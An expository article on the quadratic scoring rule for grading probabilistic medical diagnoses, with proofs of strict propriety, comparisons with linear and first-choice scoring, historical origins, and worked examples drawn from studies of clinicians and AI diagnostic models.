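# The quadratic scoring rule for probabilistic diagnoses

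## Why probabilities over several diagnoses need a scoring rule

The quadratic scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilities once the correct answer is known. In medicine, it applies when a doctor or a computer program divides 100% among several possible diagnoses instead of choosing one. For a patient with acute abdominal pain, that might mean 60% for appendicitis, 20% for an inflamed gallbladder, 10% for a kidney stone and 10% for a bowel obstruction. After an operation or a scan shows which of these the patient had, the score is twice the probability given to the correct diagnosis, minus the sum of the squares of all four probabilities. Scores range from -1 to 1, and higher is better.

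The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the same score with its direction reversed, so that lower is better. Diagnosis resembles a forecast of rain or no rain, though usually with more than two possible answers. Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard (1978), in the first part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, argued that diagnostic advice should be given as probabilities because diagnosis is uncertain by nature. They also complained that researchers had put much more work into producing such probabilities than into judging them.

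Researchers now collect these probabilities from both people and machines. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (2025), Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues showed two specialists and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5 model photographs and short histories of 300 mouth lesions. Each specialist listed up to three diagnoses with probabilities adding up to 100%, and the model gave similar lists. A biopsy established the correct diagnosis. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues gave AI programs written cases with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses each and collected a probability for every candidate. Below, "assessor" means the person or program that states the probabilities.

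### What counting correct first choices discards

The main outcome in both studies was the share of cases in which the assessor's first choice was correct. The specialists in the mouth-lesion study scored 61%, and Gemini scored 55% with the best of three prompting methods. This measure is easy to understand, and it may be all that matters to someone who will act on the top diagnosis regardless of how sure the assessor was.

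The count also ignores most of what the assessor stated. Suppose two assessors both put appendicitis first, one at 51% and the other at 99%. If the patient has appendicitis, each gets one point. If the patient has a kidney stone, each gets zero, although the assessor at 99% had left at most 1% for that diagnosis. An assessor who put 49% on the kidney stone and 51% on appendicitis would get the same zero as one who gave the kidney stone no chance. Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard wrote that error rates reflect one aspect of performance "in a rather crude way".

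The rheumatology study has figures that show what goes missing. On the 52 cases whose correct diagnosis was among the options, a program called Jev chose correctly 26 times, or 50%. Its average probability on its own choice was 0.659, so it was a good deal surer than it should have been, and no count of hits could reveal that. Where Jev put at least 0.90 on its choice, it was right in 11 of 13 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was right in 21 of 22. (That is two errors against one, so the comparison between the programs is weak. But a clinic deciding which answers a doctor must check would want exactly this kind of figure, from more cases.)

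The choice of score can also change how models rank. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models that spread probabilities over four actions: ask for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. The model Jev came fourth when the chosen actions were judged by macro-F1, an average over the four actions that penalises both missed and mistaken assignments. It came first on the squared error of all four probabilities, with 0.610, where lower is better and an even spread gets 0.750. The next model got 0.630, a small gap for which the study reports no margin of error. Squared error is calculated the same way for diagnoses as for triage actions.

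### Scoring rules, expected scores and strict propriety

The rival diagnoses are numbered from 1 to n. The assessor states a probability for each, p_1 to p_n, and these are non-negative and add up to 1. The full list is called p. The correct diagnosis is number k, so p_k is the probability the assessor gave it. A second list, r, holds the probabilities the assessor really believes, which may differ from p.

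A scoring rule is a formula that turns p and k into a number, S(p, k). Before the answer arrives the assessor can't know this number, but can work out what it will be on average. For each diagnosis, take the score that p would get if that diagnosis proved correct, multiply it by the believed probability of that diagnosis, and add up the results. This is the expected score:

E(p, r) = r_1 S(p, 1) + r_2 S(p, 2) + … + r_n S(p, n)

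A scoring rule is strictly proper if an assessor's expected score is highest only when the stated probabilities are the ones believed. In symbols,

E(r, r) > E(p, r) for every p that differs from r.

If the inequality uses ≥ instead of >, the rule is only proper, which means that no other report can beat an honest one on average, but some may tie with it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the general idea to I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement to John McCarthy in 1956. They treat scores as penalties, so their inequality is reversed. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, which fits the quadratic score.

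Brier had already warned that a forecaster who knows the grading system may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather, and so may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". A strictly proper rule removes this motive, at least for an assessor who cares only about the expected score.

The list r can also be read as the true probabilities, meaning the frequencies with which the diagnoses occur among patients who present in the same way. This reading matters for programs, which may have no beliefs to conceal. The inequality then means that the most accurate probabilities get the best score on average. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) defines the term this way for clinical research. The algebra is the same under both readings, so one formula can be used both to encourage a doctor to report honestly and to pick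 the better of two programs.

Counting correct first choices is a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a hit and 0 for a miss. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is proper but not strictly proper. An assessor who believes the probability of appendicitis is 0.6, and those of three other diagnoses are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, expects 0.6 points from any statement that ranks appendicitis first, whether at 0.26 or at 1. The assessor can't raise the expected score by misreporting these probabilities, but has no incentive to report them accurately either.

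### Why paying the probability on the right answer fails

The linear rule fixes this by using the probability assigned to the right diagnosis, k, as the score: S(p, k) = p_k. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are easy to compute. An assessor who put 99% on the right diagnosis scores 0.99, and one who put 51% on it scores 0.51.

The assessor with beliefs of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 who reports them honestly has a 60% chance of scoring 0.6, a 20% chance of scoring 0.2, and two 10% chances of scoring 0.1. The average score is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the assessor instead claims to be certain of appendicitis, there is a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, for an average of 0.6, which is over 40% higher than the honest average.

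| Stated probabilities | Expected score, linear rule | Expected score, counting first choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(In the top row all four diagnoses tie for first place, and the count gives a quarter of a point whichever proves correct.)

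The example isn't a fluke of these numbers. The same thing happens with almost any beliefs, and the proof is short. Write r_max for the largest believed probability. Then

E(p, r) = r_1 p_1 + … + r_n p_n ≤ r_max (p_1 + … + p_n) = r_max,

and a statement of 1 for the likeliest diagnosis and 0 for the rest earns exactly r_max.

Under the linear rule, assessors maximize their expected score by stating certainty in the diagnosis they think most likely. That expected score is r_max, the probability they actually assign to that diagnosis. Stating their honest probabilities gives an expected score equal to the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is less than r_max unless they consider only one diagnosis possible or all the possible ones equally likely. Gneiting and Raftery reject the linear rule "despite its intuitive appeal". The best policy under it is the habit Brier warned forecasters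 against, "putting down only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them.

The linear rule also misjudges doctors and programs that make no attempt to game it. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, compare two imaginary methods that state a weekly probability of an outbreak. One always states the true probability. The other overstates probabilities above 0.5 and understates those below. The linear rule gives the exaggerating method the better long-run average. If the true probability is 0.7, the accurate method has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a method that states a probability of 1 has an expected score of 0.7. A hospital that chose its software by this rule would buy the overconfident product.

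The linear rule is still in use under other names. *CMA* (2008), a software package for statistical classification, offers it as the "average probability of correct classification" alongside Brier's score. Hassanein and colleagues use a version called "confidence-weighted recall", which is the probability that an assessor gave to the correct diagnosis if it was among the three listed. They also computed a stricter version that gives credit only when the first choice is correct, and its results closely resemble the problem Enki and colleagues describe. Gemini's first choice was correct 49% of the time, both when it was asked directly and when it was asked to criticise and revise its first answer. The direct answers were overconfident and the revised ones slightly underconfident. The direct answers scored better on the stricter recall measure but worse on the squared error of the first-choice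 probabilities, at 0.291 against 0.258, where lower is better. Hassanein and colleagues did not test the difference in squared error for statistical significance, and the three-diagnosis recall measure showed no significant gap between the two prompts, so this is only an illustration.

Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978), in the third part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, argued for proper rules in diagnosis and applied several scoring rules to data from patients with acute abdominal pain in Copenhagen. The quadratic score doubles the linear rule's p_k and subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities, which grows as the assessor concentrates probability on fewer diagnoses.

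### What the rule takes for granted

The definitions above assume that the diagnoses are mutually exclusive, that the list is complete, and that someone eventually establishes the correct answer. Brier required his weather categories to meet the first two conditions. These are easy to meet with rain and no rain, but harder to meet with diagnoses, because a patient can have two diseases at once or one that nobody listed.

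Researchers often have to adjust their cases so that each has a correct answer. In the rheumatology study, 18 of the 70 cases had no correct diagnosis among the options. Madrid-García and colleagues left those cases out of the main analysis. In a second run, they added "None of the above" to every list so that every case had a correct answer. In the mouth-lesion study, Hassanein and colleagues excluded 15 patients because their biopsies were indeterminate.

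Good stated probabilities have both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The second part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* (Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard, 1978) calls this "reliability" and requires that a diagnosis called 90% certain prove correct nine times out of ten on average. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate patients with different diagnoses. An assessor who gives every patient the same list of probabilities has no discrimination, even if the list matches the overall frequencies exactly.

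## How the formula is built and why honesty maximises it

In symbols, the quadratic score of a list p, when diagnosis k proves correct, is

Q(p, k) = 2p_k − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²)

The first term is a reward. The sum of squares in the bracket is a penalty that applies whichever diagnosis proves correct. With four diagnoses, the penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for an even spread and 1² = 1 for certainty. "Concentration" below means this sum of squares.

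For the patient with abdominal pain, the assessor gave 0.6 to appendicitis, 0.2 to the gallbladder and 0.1 to each of the other two diagnoses, so the concentration is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. The score is twice the probability given to the diagnosis the surgeon finds, minus 0.42. That is 1.2 - 0.42 = 0.78 for appendicitis, 0.4 - 0.42 = -0.02 for the gallbladder, and 0.2 - 0.42 = -0.22 for either of the others.

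To see how the charge discourages exaggeration, suppose an assessor believes exactly those four probabilities and considers moving one percentage point from the gallbladder to appendicitis. The move raises the expected reward by 2 × 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.008, whatever the starting point. The increase in the charge does depend on the starting point, because adding a point to a large number raises its square by more than adding a point to a small one. If the assessor has stated 0.5 for appendicitis and 0.3 for the gallbladder, the move adds only 0.0042 to the charge, so the expected score rises. At 0.6 and 0.2 it adds 0.0082, slightly more than the gain in reward, so the assessor does best to stop at the honest numbers. Under the linear rule, which has no charge, every such move raises the expected score.

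The 2 in front of p_k matters as much as the squares do. Replace it with some other number c, and the assessor's best statement for each diagnosis becomes

p_i = (c/2) r_i + (1 − c/2)/n,

as long as none of these comes out negative. With c = 1, that is a half-and-half mixture of the honest list and an even spread, which in the example means stating 0.425, 0.225, 0.175 and 0.175. With c = 3 the best statement is 0.775, 0.175, 0.025 and 0.025, which is much too sure. Only c = 2 leaves the beliefs as they are.

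### One minus a squared distance

The formula has a second form that looks quite different. Write the truth as a list of its own, with 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for all the others. The assessor's error on the correct diagnosis is 1 − p_k, and on every other diagnosis it is simply the probability stated. Square the errors and add them up:

(1 − p_k)² + (sum of p_i² over the other diagnoses) = 1 − 2p_k + (p_1² + … + p_n²)

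The right-hand side is 1 − Q, so

Q(p, k) = 1 − (squared distance between p and the truth).

"Distance" here means ordinary geometric distance, with each list as a point in a space that has one axis per diagnosis. If the patient in the example has appendicitis, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.22, so the score is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, as before.

This form shows that a perfect statement scores 1. It also shows why the rule looks different in different books. Brier used the squared distance itself as a penalty. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter on forecasting, uses the negative of the squared distance, so its scores are 1 lower than Q. Neither change affects which statement is best.

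### Why the honest list earns the most

The proof needs only school algebra. Start with the expected score, with Q as the scoring rule:

E(p, r) = r_1 Q(p, 1) + r_2 Q(p, 2) + … + r_n Q(p, n)

Every one of these scores contains the same charge. The believed probabilities add up to 1, so the charge comes through the averaging unchanged, and only the reward varies:

E(p, r) = 2(r_1 p_1 + … + r_n p_n) − (p_1² + … + p_n²)

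Now add the sum of the r_i² and subtract it again. For each diagnosis, the terms 2 r_i p_i − p_i² − r_i² are exactly −(r_i − p_i)², which gives

E(p, r) = (r_1² + … + r_n²) − [(r_1 − p_1)² + … + (r_n − p_n)²]

The assessor has no control over the first bracket, because it contains only beliefs. The second bracket is a sum of squares, so it is zero when every p_i equals r_i and positive otherwise. Any statement that differs from the assessor's beliefs therefore has a lower expected score, which makes the rule strictly proper. The expected loss is the squared distance between the stated list and the believed one.

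If the assessor in the example reports honestly, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.78 − 0.2 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.42.

| Stated probabilities | Score if appendicitis | Score if gallbladder | Score if stone or obstruction | Expected score | Expected score loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.665 | 0.065 | -0.035 | 0.405 | 0.015 |
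| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 (honest) | 0.78 | -0.02 | -0.22 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.945 | -0.455 | -0.555 | 0.365 | 0.055 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Certainty, the best policy under the linear rule, is now the worst statement in the table. It scores lower than an even spread, which gives the clinician no information. The table also shows that lowering the stated probability of appendicitis from the honest 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the average score by only 0.015. Because the loss grows with the square of the misstatement, halving a misstatement cuts the loss to a quarter, so the rule penalises large distortions heavily and small ones hardly at all.

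The honest expectation, 0.42, equals the concentration of the list because the second bracket is zero when p = r, which leaves only the sum of the squared beliefs. An honest assessor therefore expects a high score when a patient's diagnosis is nearly settled and a low one when many diagnoses are about equally likely. In *The Inductive Logic of Information Systems*, a paper from the 1980s, Dalkey (2013) values a source of information, such as a medical test, by calculating the expected score of the updated probabilities after each possible result and averaging over the results.

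### What else follows from the algebra

The same proof works when r stands for the true frequencies and not for anyone's beliefs. Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie (2015), in *How to show a probabilistic model is better*, use it this way to compare computer models. Their problem is that nobody ever observes the true probabilities for a given case, only what happened, so it seems impossible to measure how far a model was from them. But the unknown first bracket is the same for every model that faces the same cases, and it cancels when one average score is subtracted from another. If one program averages 0.50 and a second averages 0.44 on the same patients, the estimate is that the first was closer to the true probabilities by 0.06 in average squared distance. How close either of them came remains unknown. (With few patients the 0.06 may also be luck.)

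Brier had an earlier version of the result, about a forecaster who can't tell one day from another and so states the same probabilities every time. This forecaster scores best by stating the frequencies with which the outcomes actually occur. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten. When his scores are converted to quadratic scores, stating 0.3 for rain every time averages 0.58. Stating 0.2 averages 0.56, a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, in line with the proof. Ruling out rain on all ten occasions would average 0.40. The ten forecasts in Brier's table, which varied with the weather, averaged 0.81.

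The scores can also be rescaled without removing the incentive to be honest. Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the psychologist Masanao Toda proved in 1963 that a linear transformation of a strictly proper rule is also strictly proper. The multiplier must be positive if higher scores are to remain better. A teaching hospital that doesn't want to give students negative marks can multiply every score by 50 and add 50 to get a scale from 0 to 100.

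The proof assumes that the assessor's believed probabilities add up to 1, which real hunches may not. Suppose a doctor's confidence in four diagnoses is 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 1.2. If the doctor uses those numbers as weights, the charge counts 1.2 times, and the weighted score is highest when the doctor states each number divided by 1.2, or about 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (2021), the philosopher John Norton describes this as rewarding people for lying about their beliefs, which is harsh, since most clinicians would regard the adjustment as tidying up. Norton also concedes that a weighted sum whose weights don't add up to 1 isn't really an expectation, so it is unclear what such a doctor would be maximising.

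### Why the errors have to be squared

Squaring the errors is essential to the rule, not just convenient. If a grader cubed them to punish big errors more heavily, or used the plain size of each error for simplicity, honesty would no longer always maximise the expected score. An example with two possible diagnoses is enough to show this.

Let the assessor believe that the first diagnosis has probability r and state p for it, leaving 1 − p for the second. The penalty is the size of each error raised to a power s, added over both diagnoses. If the first diagnosis is correct, both errors are 1 − p and the penalty is 2(1 − p)^s. If the second is correct, both errors are p and the penalty is 2p^s. The expected penalty is

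2[r(1 − p)^s + (1 − r)p^s].

For any s above 1 this has a single lowest point, where its slope with respect to p is zero. Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)]^(1/(s − 1)).

The fraction on the left is the stated odds, and the fraction on the right is the believed odds. The two are equal for every r only if the exponent 1/(s − 1) is 1, which means s = 2. At any other power above 1, honesty maximises the expected score only when r is 0, 0.5 or 1.

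An assessor who believes in a diagnosis at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, does best to state 0.67 if errors are cubed and 0.61 if they are raised to the fourth power, because heavier punishment of large errors rewards hedging towards the middle. With a power of 1.5, the best statement is 0.94, which is more extreme than the belief. At s = 1 the penalty is 2(1 − p_k), so grading by the plain size of the errors is the linear rule expressed as a penalty, and the best statement is 1. Powers below 1 also make certainty the best statement.

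Norton also works out what happens with more diagnoses if the assessor may state any numbers between 0 and 1, even if they don't total 1. If the formula uses cubes, an assessor with beliefs of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 should state about 0.55, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.25, which total 1.38. With a power of 1.5, the best numbers total about 0.78. With squares, the assessor should state the four honest probabilities, even without being told to make them total 1.

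Norton uses this point to object to a 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce that anyone who cares about accuracy should have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is at a squared distance of 0.52 from the truth whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each reduces that to 0.50 in both cases. Norton objects that, with more than two outcomes, the argument works only if the error is squared, and not for any other power. With 28 outcomes and fourth powers, for instance, the best list that treats all outcomes alike gives each of them 1/4, so they add up to 7 rather than 1. On this view, accuracy alone proves very little, because choosing the square already assumes the conclusion.

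Joyce's original argument limited the permissible measures by imposing conditions meant to be reasonable in themselves. One was a symmetry condition, which only the square satisfies among the powers. Norton finds no reason to accept that condition except that it gives the desired answer. The dispute is about whether beliefs should be probabilities at all. Someone grading diagnoses has already asked for probabilities, and Norton accepts that choosing a rule to suit probabilities is harmless in that case.

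Norton is right, as a matter of logic, that a power of 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to spoil the argument, but the practical effect is tiny. With a power of 2.01, a doctor who believes 0.8 should state 0.798, a difference too small to change anyone's treatment. Using cubes instead of squares would distort the stated probability enough to matter.

The result applies only to penalties that raise the error on the correct diagnosis and the errors on the others to the same power. A rule that cubes the probabilities given to wrong diagnoses can still be strictly proper if the penalty on the correct one is changed from (1 − p_k)³ to 1 − 1.5p_k² + p_k³, which Norton's method gives. The square is special because the same simple measure of error works for both the correct diagnosis and the wrong ones.

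### Where the rule came from

Brier's 1950 paper gives the score as a squared distance, not in the form with 2p_k. The proposal was practical, and a section of the US Weather Bureau had already been trying the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts covering six hours each. Brier attributed most of the criticism it had received to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence. The paper shows that the best constant forecast matches the observed frequencies, and it asserts that the score encourages "unbiased estimates" in general. It doesn't set out the expected score of a person with private beliefs.

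The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted to use scoring to elicit beliefs from experts and students. Norton recounts that he imagined a geologist advising on where to drill for oil, whose fee would depend on how the stated probabilities scored after the drilling. De Finetti also proposed that students answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities and receive a Brier score as their mark. Like a diagnosis, a multiple-choice question has several rival answers, one of which is correct.

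Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, sought the same thing for American educational and personnel testing. They name four people who had independently devised ways of scoring probabilities that made honesty the best strategy: Toda in Japan, van Naerssen and de Finetti in Europe, and Thornton Roby in the United States. At least one of these methods, Roby's, was the spherical score rather than the quadratic rule. Roby (1964), in *Belief States*, had 24 college students spread 12 betting points over four possible mixtures of blue and white chips in an urn. The score was the number of points on the correct mixture divided by the square root of the sum of squares of all the bets. The quadratic rule uses the same quantities but subtracts the sum of squares instead of dividing by its square root.

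Robert Winkler's papers of the late 1960s came next, as the general theory of such rules took shape. Bickel cites Winkler's 1968 paper alongside Toda and Roby for the definition of strict properness, but credits nobody for the 2p_k form in which he writes the quadratic rule. The economist Reinhard Selten wrote in 1998 that he knew of nobody who had described the quadratic rule before Brier. Since Brier's form and the 2p_k form differ only by a constant and a change of sign, Brier has a good claim to the rule itself. Who first wrote it as 2p_k minus the sum of squares is still unclear.

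## What scores between -1 and 1 mean

A score of 1 requires certainty in the correct diagnosis, and a score of -1 requires certainty in a wrong one. Q can't exceed 1 because it is 1 minus a sum of squared errors, and it equals 1 only if every error is zero.

The lower limit comes from the other form, 2p_k minus the concentration. The first term can't be negative. The concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities, and it is at most 1 because the probabilities sum to 1 and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. Q is therefore at least -1. It equals -1 only if the assessor gives the correct diagnosis no probability and the concentration is 1. For the concentration to be 1, each probability must equal its own square, which means it is 0 or 1, so the assessor must give all the probability to a single wrong diagnosis.

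Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, derives the same limits on Brier's scale by counting errors. A forecaster who is certain and wrong makes an error of 1 on the true outcome, 1 on the favoured outcome, and 0 on the rest. The squared errors add up to 2 however many outcomes there are, so the limits of Q don't depend on the number of diagnoses either.

An assessor who always claims certainty scores either 1 or −1 on each diagnosis. If a is the share of correct diagnoses, the average score is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so such an assessor averages 0 when right half the time.

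### An even spread earns 1/n

An assessor who knows nothing, and so assigns 1/n to each of n diagnoses, scores above 0. The reward is 2/n and the concentration is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so the score is 2/n − 1/n = 1/n whichever diagnosis proves correct. That is 0.5 for two diagnoses, 0.25 for four and 0.1 for ten.

Only the even spread guarantees a score of at least 1/n. For any list p, the plain average of its n possible scores is 2/n minus the concentration. The concentration is lowest, at 1/n, when the spread is even. Any other list therefore has an average below 1/n, so at least one of its possible scores is below 1/n.

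An honest assessor still expects to score at least 1/n, the score for giving all n diagnoses equal probability, because replacing the believed probabilities with equal ones can never raise the expected score. For the patient with abdominal pain, doing so would lower it by 0.17.

This expectation rests on the assessor's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who sincerely reports certainty in every diagnosis expects to average 1. With four diagnoses on the list, this person must be right in 62.5% of cases to match the 0.25 average of an assessor who knows nothing, because 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. With two diagnoses, the figure is 75%.

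In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes a football prediction contest in the mathematics department at the University of York, where entrants give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. MacKay calls the even spread, with a third on each result, the "forecast to beat". A chimpanzee throwing darts, in MacKay's view, is more like someone who picks one result at random and declares it certain, although people sometimes compare it to the entrant who chooses the even spread. On the quadratic scale, the random picker averages -1/3, while the even spread earns 1/3. Neither forecast uses any knowledge of football, so the difference comes entirely from the false claim of certainty.

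In *Evaluation Scores for Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij tested a computer model that uses symptoms and test results to calculate a probability for each of six stages of oesophageal cancer. On 156 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, the model averaged 0.71, after conversion from Brier's scale. Assigning equal probabilities to the six stages would score 0.17. Using the recorded frequency of each stage as its probability for every patient would average 0.24, which equals the concentration of those frequencies. They conclude that the model is "quite informed".

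That seems fair, but the two benchmarks are easy to beat. The model's first choice was correct for 133 of the 156 patients, or 85%. If it had put probability 1 on each first choice, it would have averaged 2 × 0.853 − 1 = 0.71, the same as its actual score. Putting 0.85 on the first choice and 0.03 on each other stage, for every patient, would have averaged 0.73, though only someone who already knew how often the model was right could have chosen those numbers. The model was probably too cautious about its first choices, which can't be seen by comparing it with an even spread.

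### The range for a given probability on the correct diagnosis

Two assessors can give the correct diagnosis the same probability and get different scores, because the score also depends on how they divide the remaining probability among the other diagnoses. This is a common objection to the rule, and the logarithmic score avoids it.

Hold p_k fixed. The wrong diagnoses share 1 − p_k between them. Their squares add up to the most when one of them has all of it, which gives (1 − p_k)². They add up to the least when all n − 1 have equal shares, which gives (1 − p_k)²/(n − 1). So

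lowest score = 2p_k − p_k² − (1 − p_k)² = 4p_k − 2p_k² − 1

highest score = 2p_k − p_k² − (1 − p_k)²/(n − 1)

The lowest score is the same for every n. With two diagnoses, only one is wrong, so the two formulas agree and p_k alone determines the score.

| Probability on the correct diagnosis | Lowest for any n, and the only score for n = 2 | Highest, n = 4 | Highest, n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
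| 0 | -1 | -0.33 | -0.11 |
| 0.1 | -0.62 | -0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | -0.28 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a given p_k, the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores is (1 − p_k)²(n − 2)/(n − 1), which is very small when the assessor put 0.9 on the correct diagnosis but large when they put 0.1 on it. The assessor in the running example put 0.6 on appendicitis and scored 0.78 when that was correct, close to the highest possible 0.79. Putting the other 0.4 entirely on the gallbladder would have lowered the score to 0.68. Bickel points out that, with four options, an assessor who put only 0.51 on the correct answer and spread the rest evenly would also score 0.68.

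The formulas also work backwards. For a score of -1/(n − 1) or more, the probability on the correct diagnosis lies between

1 − √[(1 − Q)(n − 1)/n] and 1 − √[(1 − Q)/2].

With four diagnoses, a score of 0.28 could mean a probability of anywhere from 0.27 to 0.40 on the correct diagnosis. In *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, Bickel (2010) gives this range as a reason not to grade students by the quadratic rule, since one student can put more probability on the right answer than another and get a lower mark. The range is narrow enough to be informative to someone reading a single published score.

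The top row of the table may bother a clinician more, because it covers assessors who gave the patient's actual disease no chance. If they were certain of another diagnosis, they score -1. If they spread their probability evenly over the other diagnoses, they score -1/(n − 1), which is only -0.11 on a list of ten. Spreading it evenly over all ten would have scored 0.10. So ruling out the correct diagnosis can lower the score by as little as 0.21 compared with knowing nothing, even though a doctor who acts on the list might never order the test that would find the disease.

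### Where the score turns positive

The two limits are easier to solve in this form:

lowest score = 1 − 2(1 − p_k)²

highest score = 1 − (1 − p_k)² n/(n − 1)

The score is always positive when p_k, the probability given to the correct diagnosis, is above 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. With n diagnoses, it is always negative when p_k is below 1 − √((n − 1)/n), which is about 0.13 for four diagnoses and 0.05 for ten. Between these thresholds, the sign depends on how the assessor divided the remaining probability among the wrong diagnoses. For example, with four diagnoses and p_k = 0.2, the score is 0.15 if the rest is spread evenly and -0.28 if it is all on one wrong diagnosis.

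A positive score therefore doesn't mean that the first choice was right, but a score below 1/n, where n is the number of diagnoses on the list, does mean that it was wrong. If the correct diagnosis has the largest probability on the list, then each p_i² is at most p_i × p_k, so the concentration is at most p_k, and Q is at least 2p_k − p_k = p_k. The largest of n probabilities is never below 1/n, so an assessor whose first choice is correct always scores at least 1/n.

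The score also has an upper limit of 0.5 when the first choice is wrong. If some wrong diagnosis j has at least as much probability as the correct diagnosis k, the squared distance from the truth is at least (1 − p_k)² + p_j². That is at least (1 − p_k)² + p_k², which is never below 0.5. With four diagnoses, a score above 0.5 means the first choice was right, a score below 0.25 means it was wrong, and a score in between could mean either. With two diagnoses, both limits are 0.5, so the score alone is enough to determine whether the first choice was right.

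The cancer model produced some scores in this range. For one patient with stage III disease, it gave stage III a probability of 0.362, stage IVA 0.350 and stage IVB 0.288. The most probable stage was correct, and the score was 0.39. For another stage III patient, it gave stage IIA 0.375, stage III 0.371 and the other four stages small probabilities. The most probable stage was wrong, but the score was 0.44. The second score was higher because the reward was about the same and the probabilities were less concentrated. Van der Gaag and Renooij regard this as a more balanced assessment than simply counting one diagnosis as right and the other as wrong, since the correct stage in the second case was less than half a percentage point behind.

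They also report average scores for each combination of true stage and first choice. Their figures imply an average of about 0.82 for the 133 patients whom the model staged correctly and 0.06 for the 23 whom it didn't. Although 0.06 is positive, it is a poor score, because an even spread earns 0.17.

People do read the sign this way. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes an online program in which users answer thousands of questions with probabilities and see a score after each one. On true-or-false questions, users expected to gain points if they put more than 50% on the right option and lose points if they put more than 50% on the wrong one. Under the quadratic rule, a user who puts only 40% on the right option still gains 0.28. Users also expected to score 0 when they had no idea, but giving each of n options the same probability earns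 1/n. Greenberg bases these observations on user testing and gives no counts, so they don't show how common the misreading is. But the mistake is easy to make, and a hospital that shows doctors their raw scores should expect it from some of them.

### How the length of the list changes the score

Suppose an assessor gives appendicitis 0.6 and puts the remaining 0.4 under "other". If the patient has appendicitis, the score is 1.2 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.68. A second assessor also gives appendicitis 0.6 but divides "other" into four named diagnoses at 0.1 each, and scores 1.2 − 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.80. The second assessor was no surer of appendicitis and scored 0.12 higher only because the form had more categories for the remaining 0.4.

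But if the patient has one of the other diseases, the assessor with two entries scores 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28, while the assessor with five scores only 0.2 − 0.40 = -0.20. Weighted by their beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score is 0.52 for the short list and 0.40 for the long one. The long list's expected score is lower because naming the exact disease is harder than saying "other".

Splitting the correct diagnosis also lowers the score. If the list separates perforated from non-perforated appendicitis, and the assessor gives each 0.3 and a single "other" entry 0.4, the score falls from 0.68 to 0.6 − 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.26.

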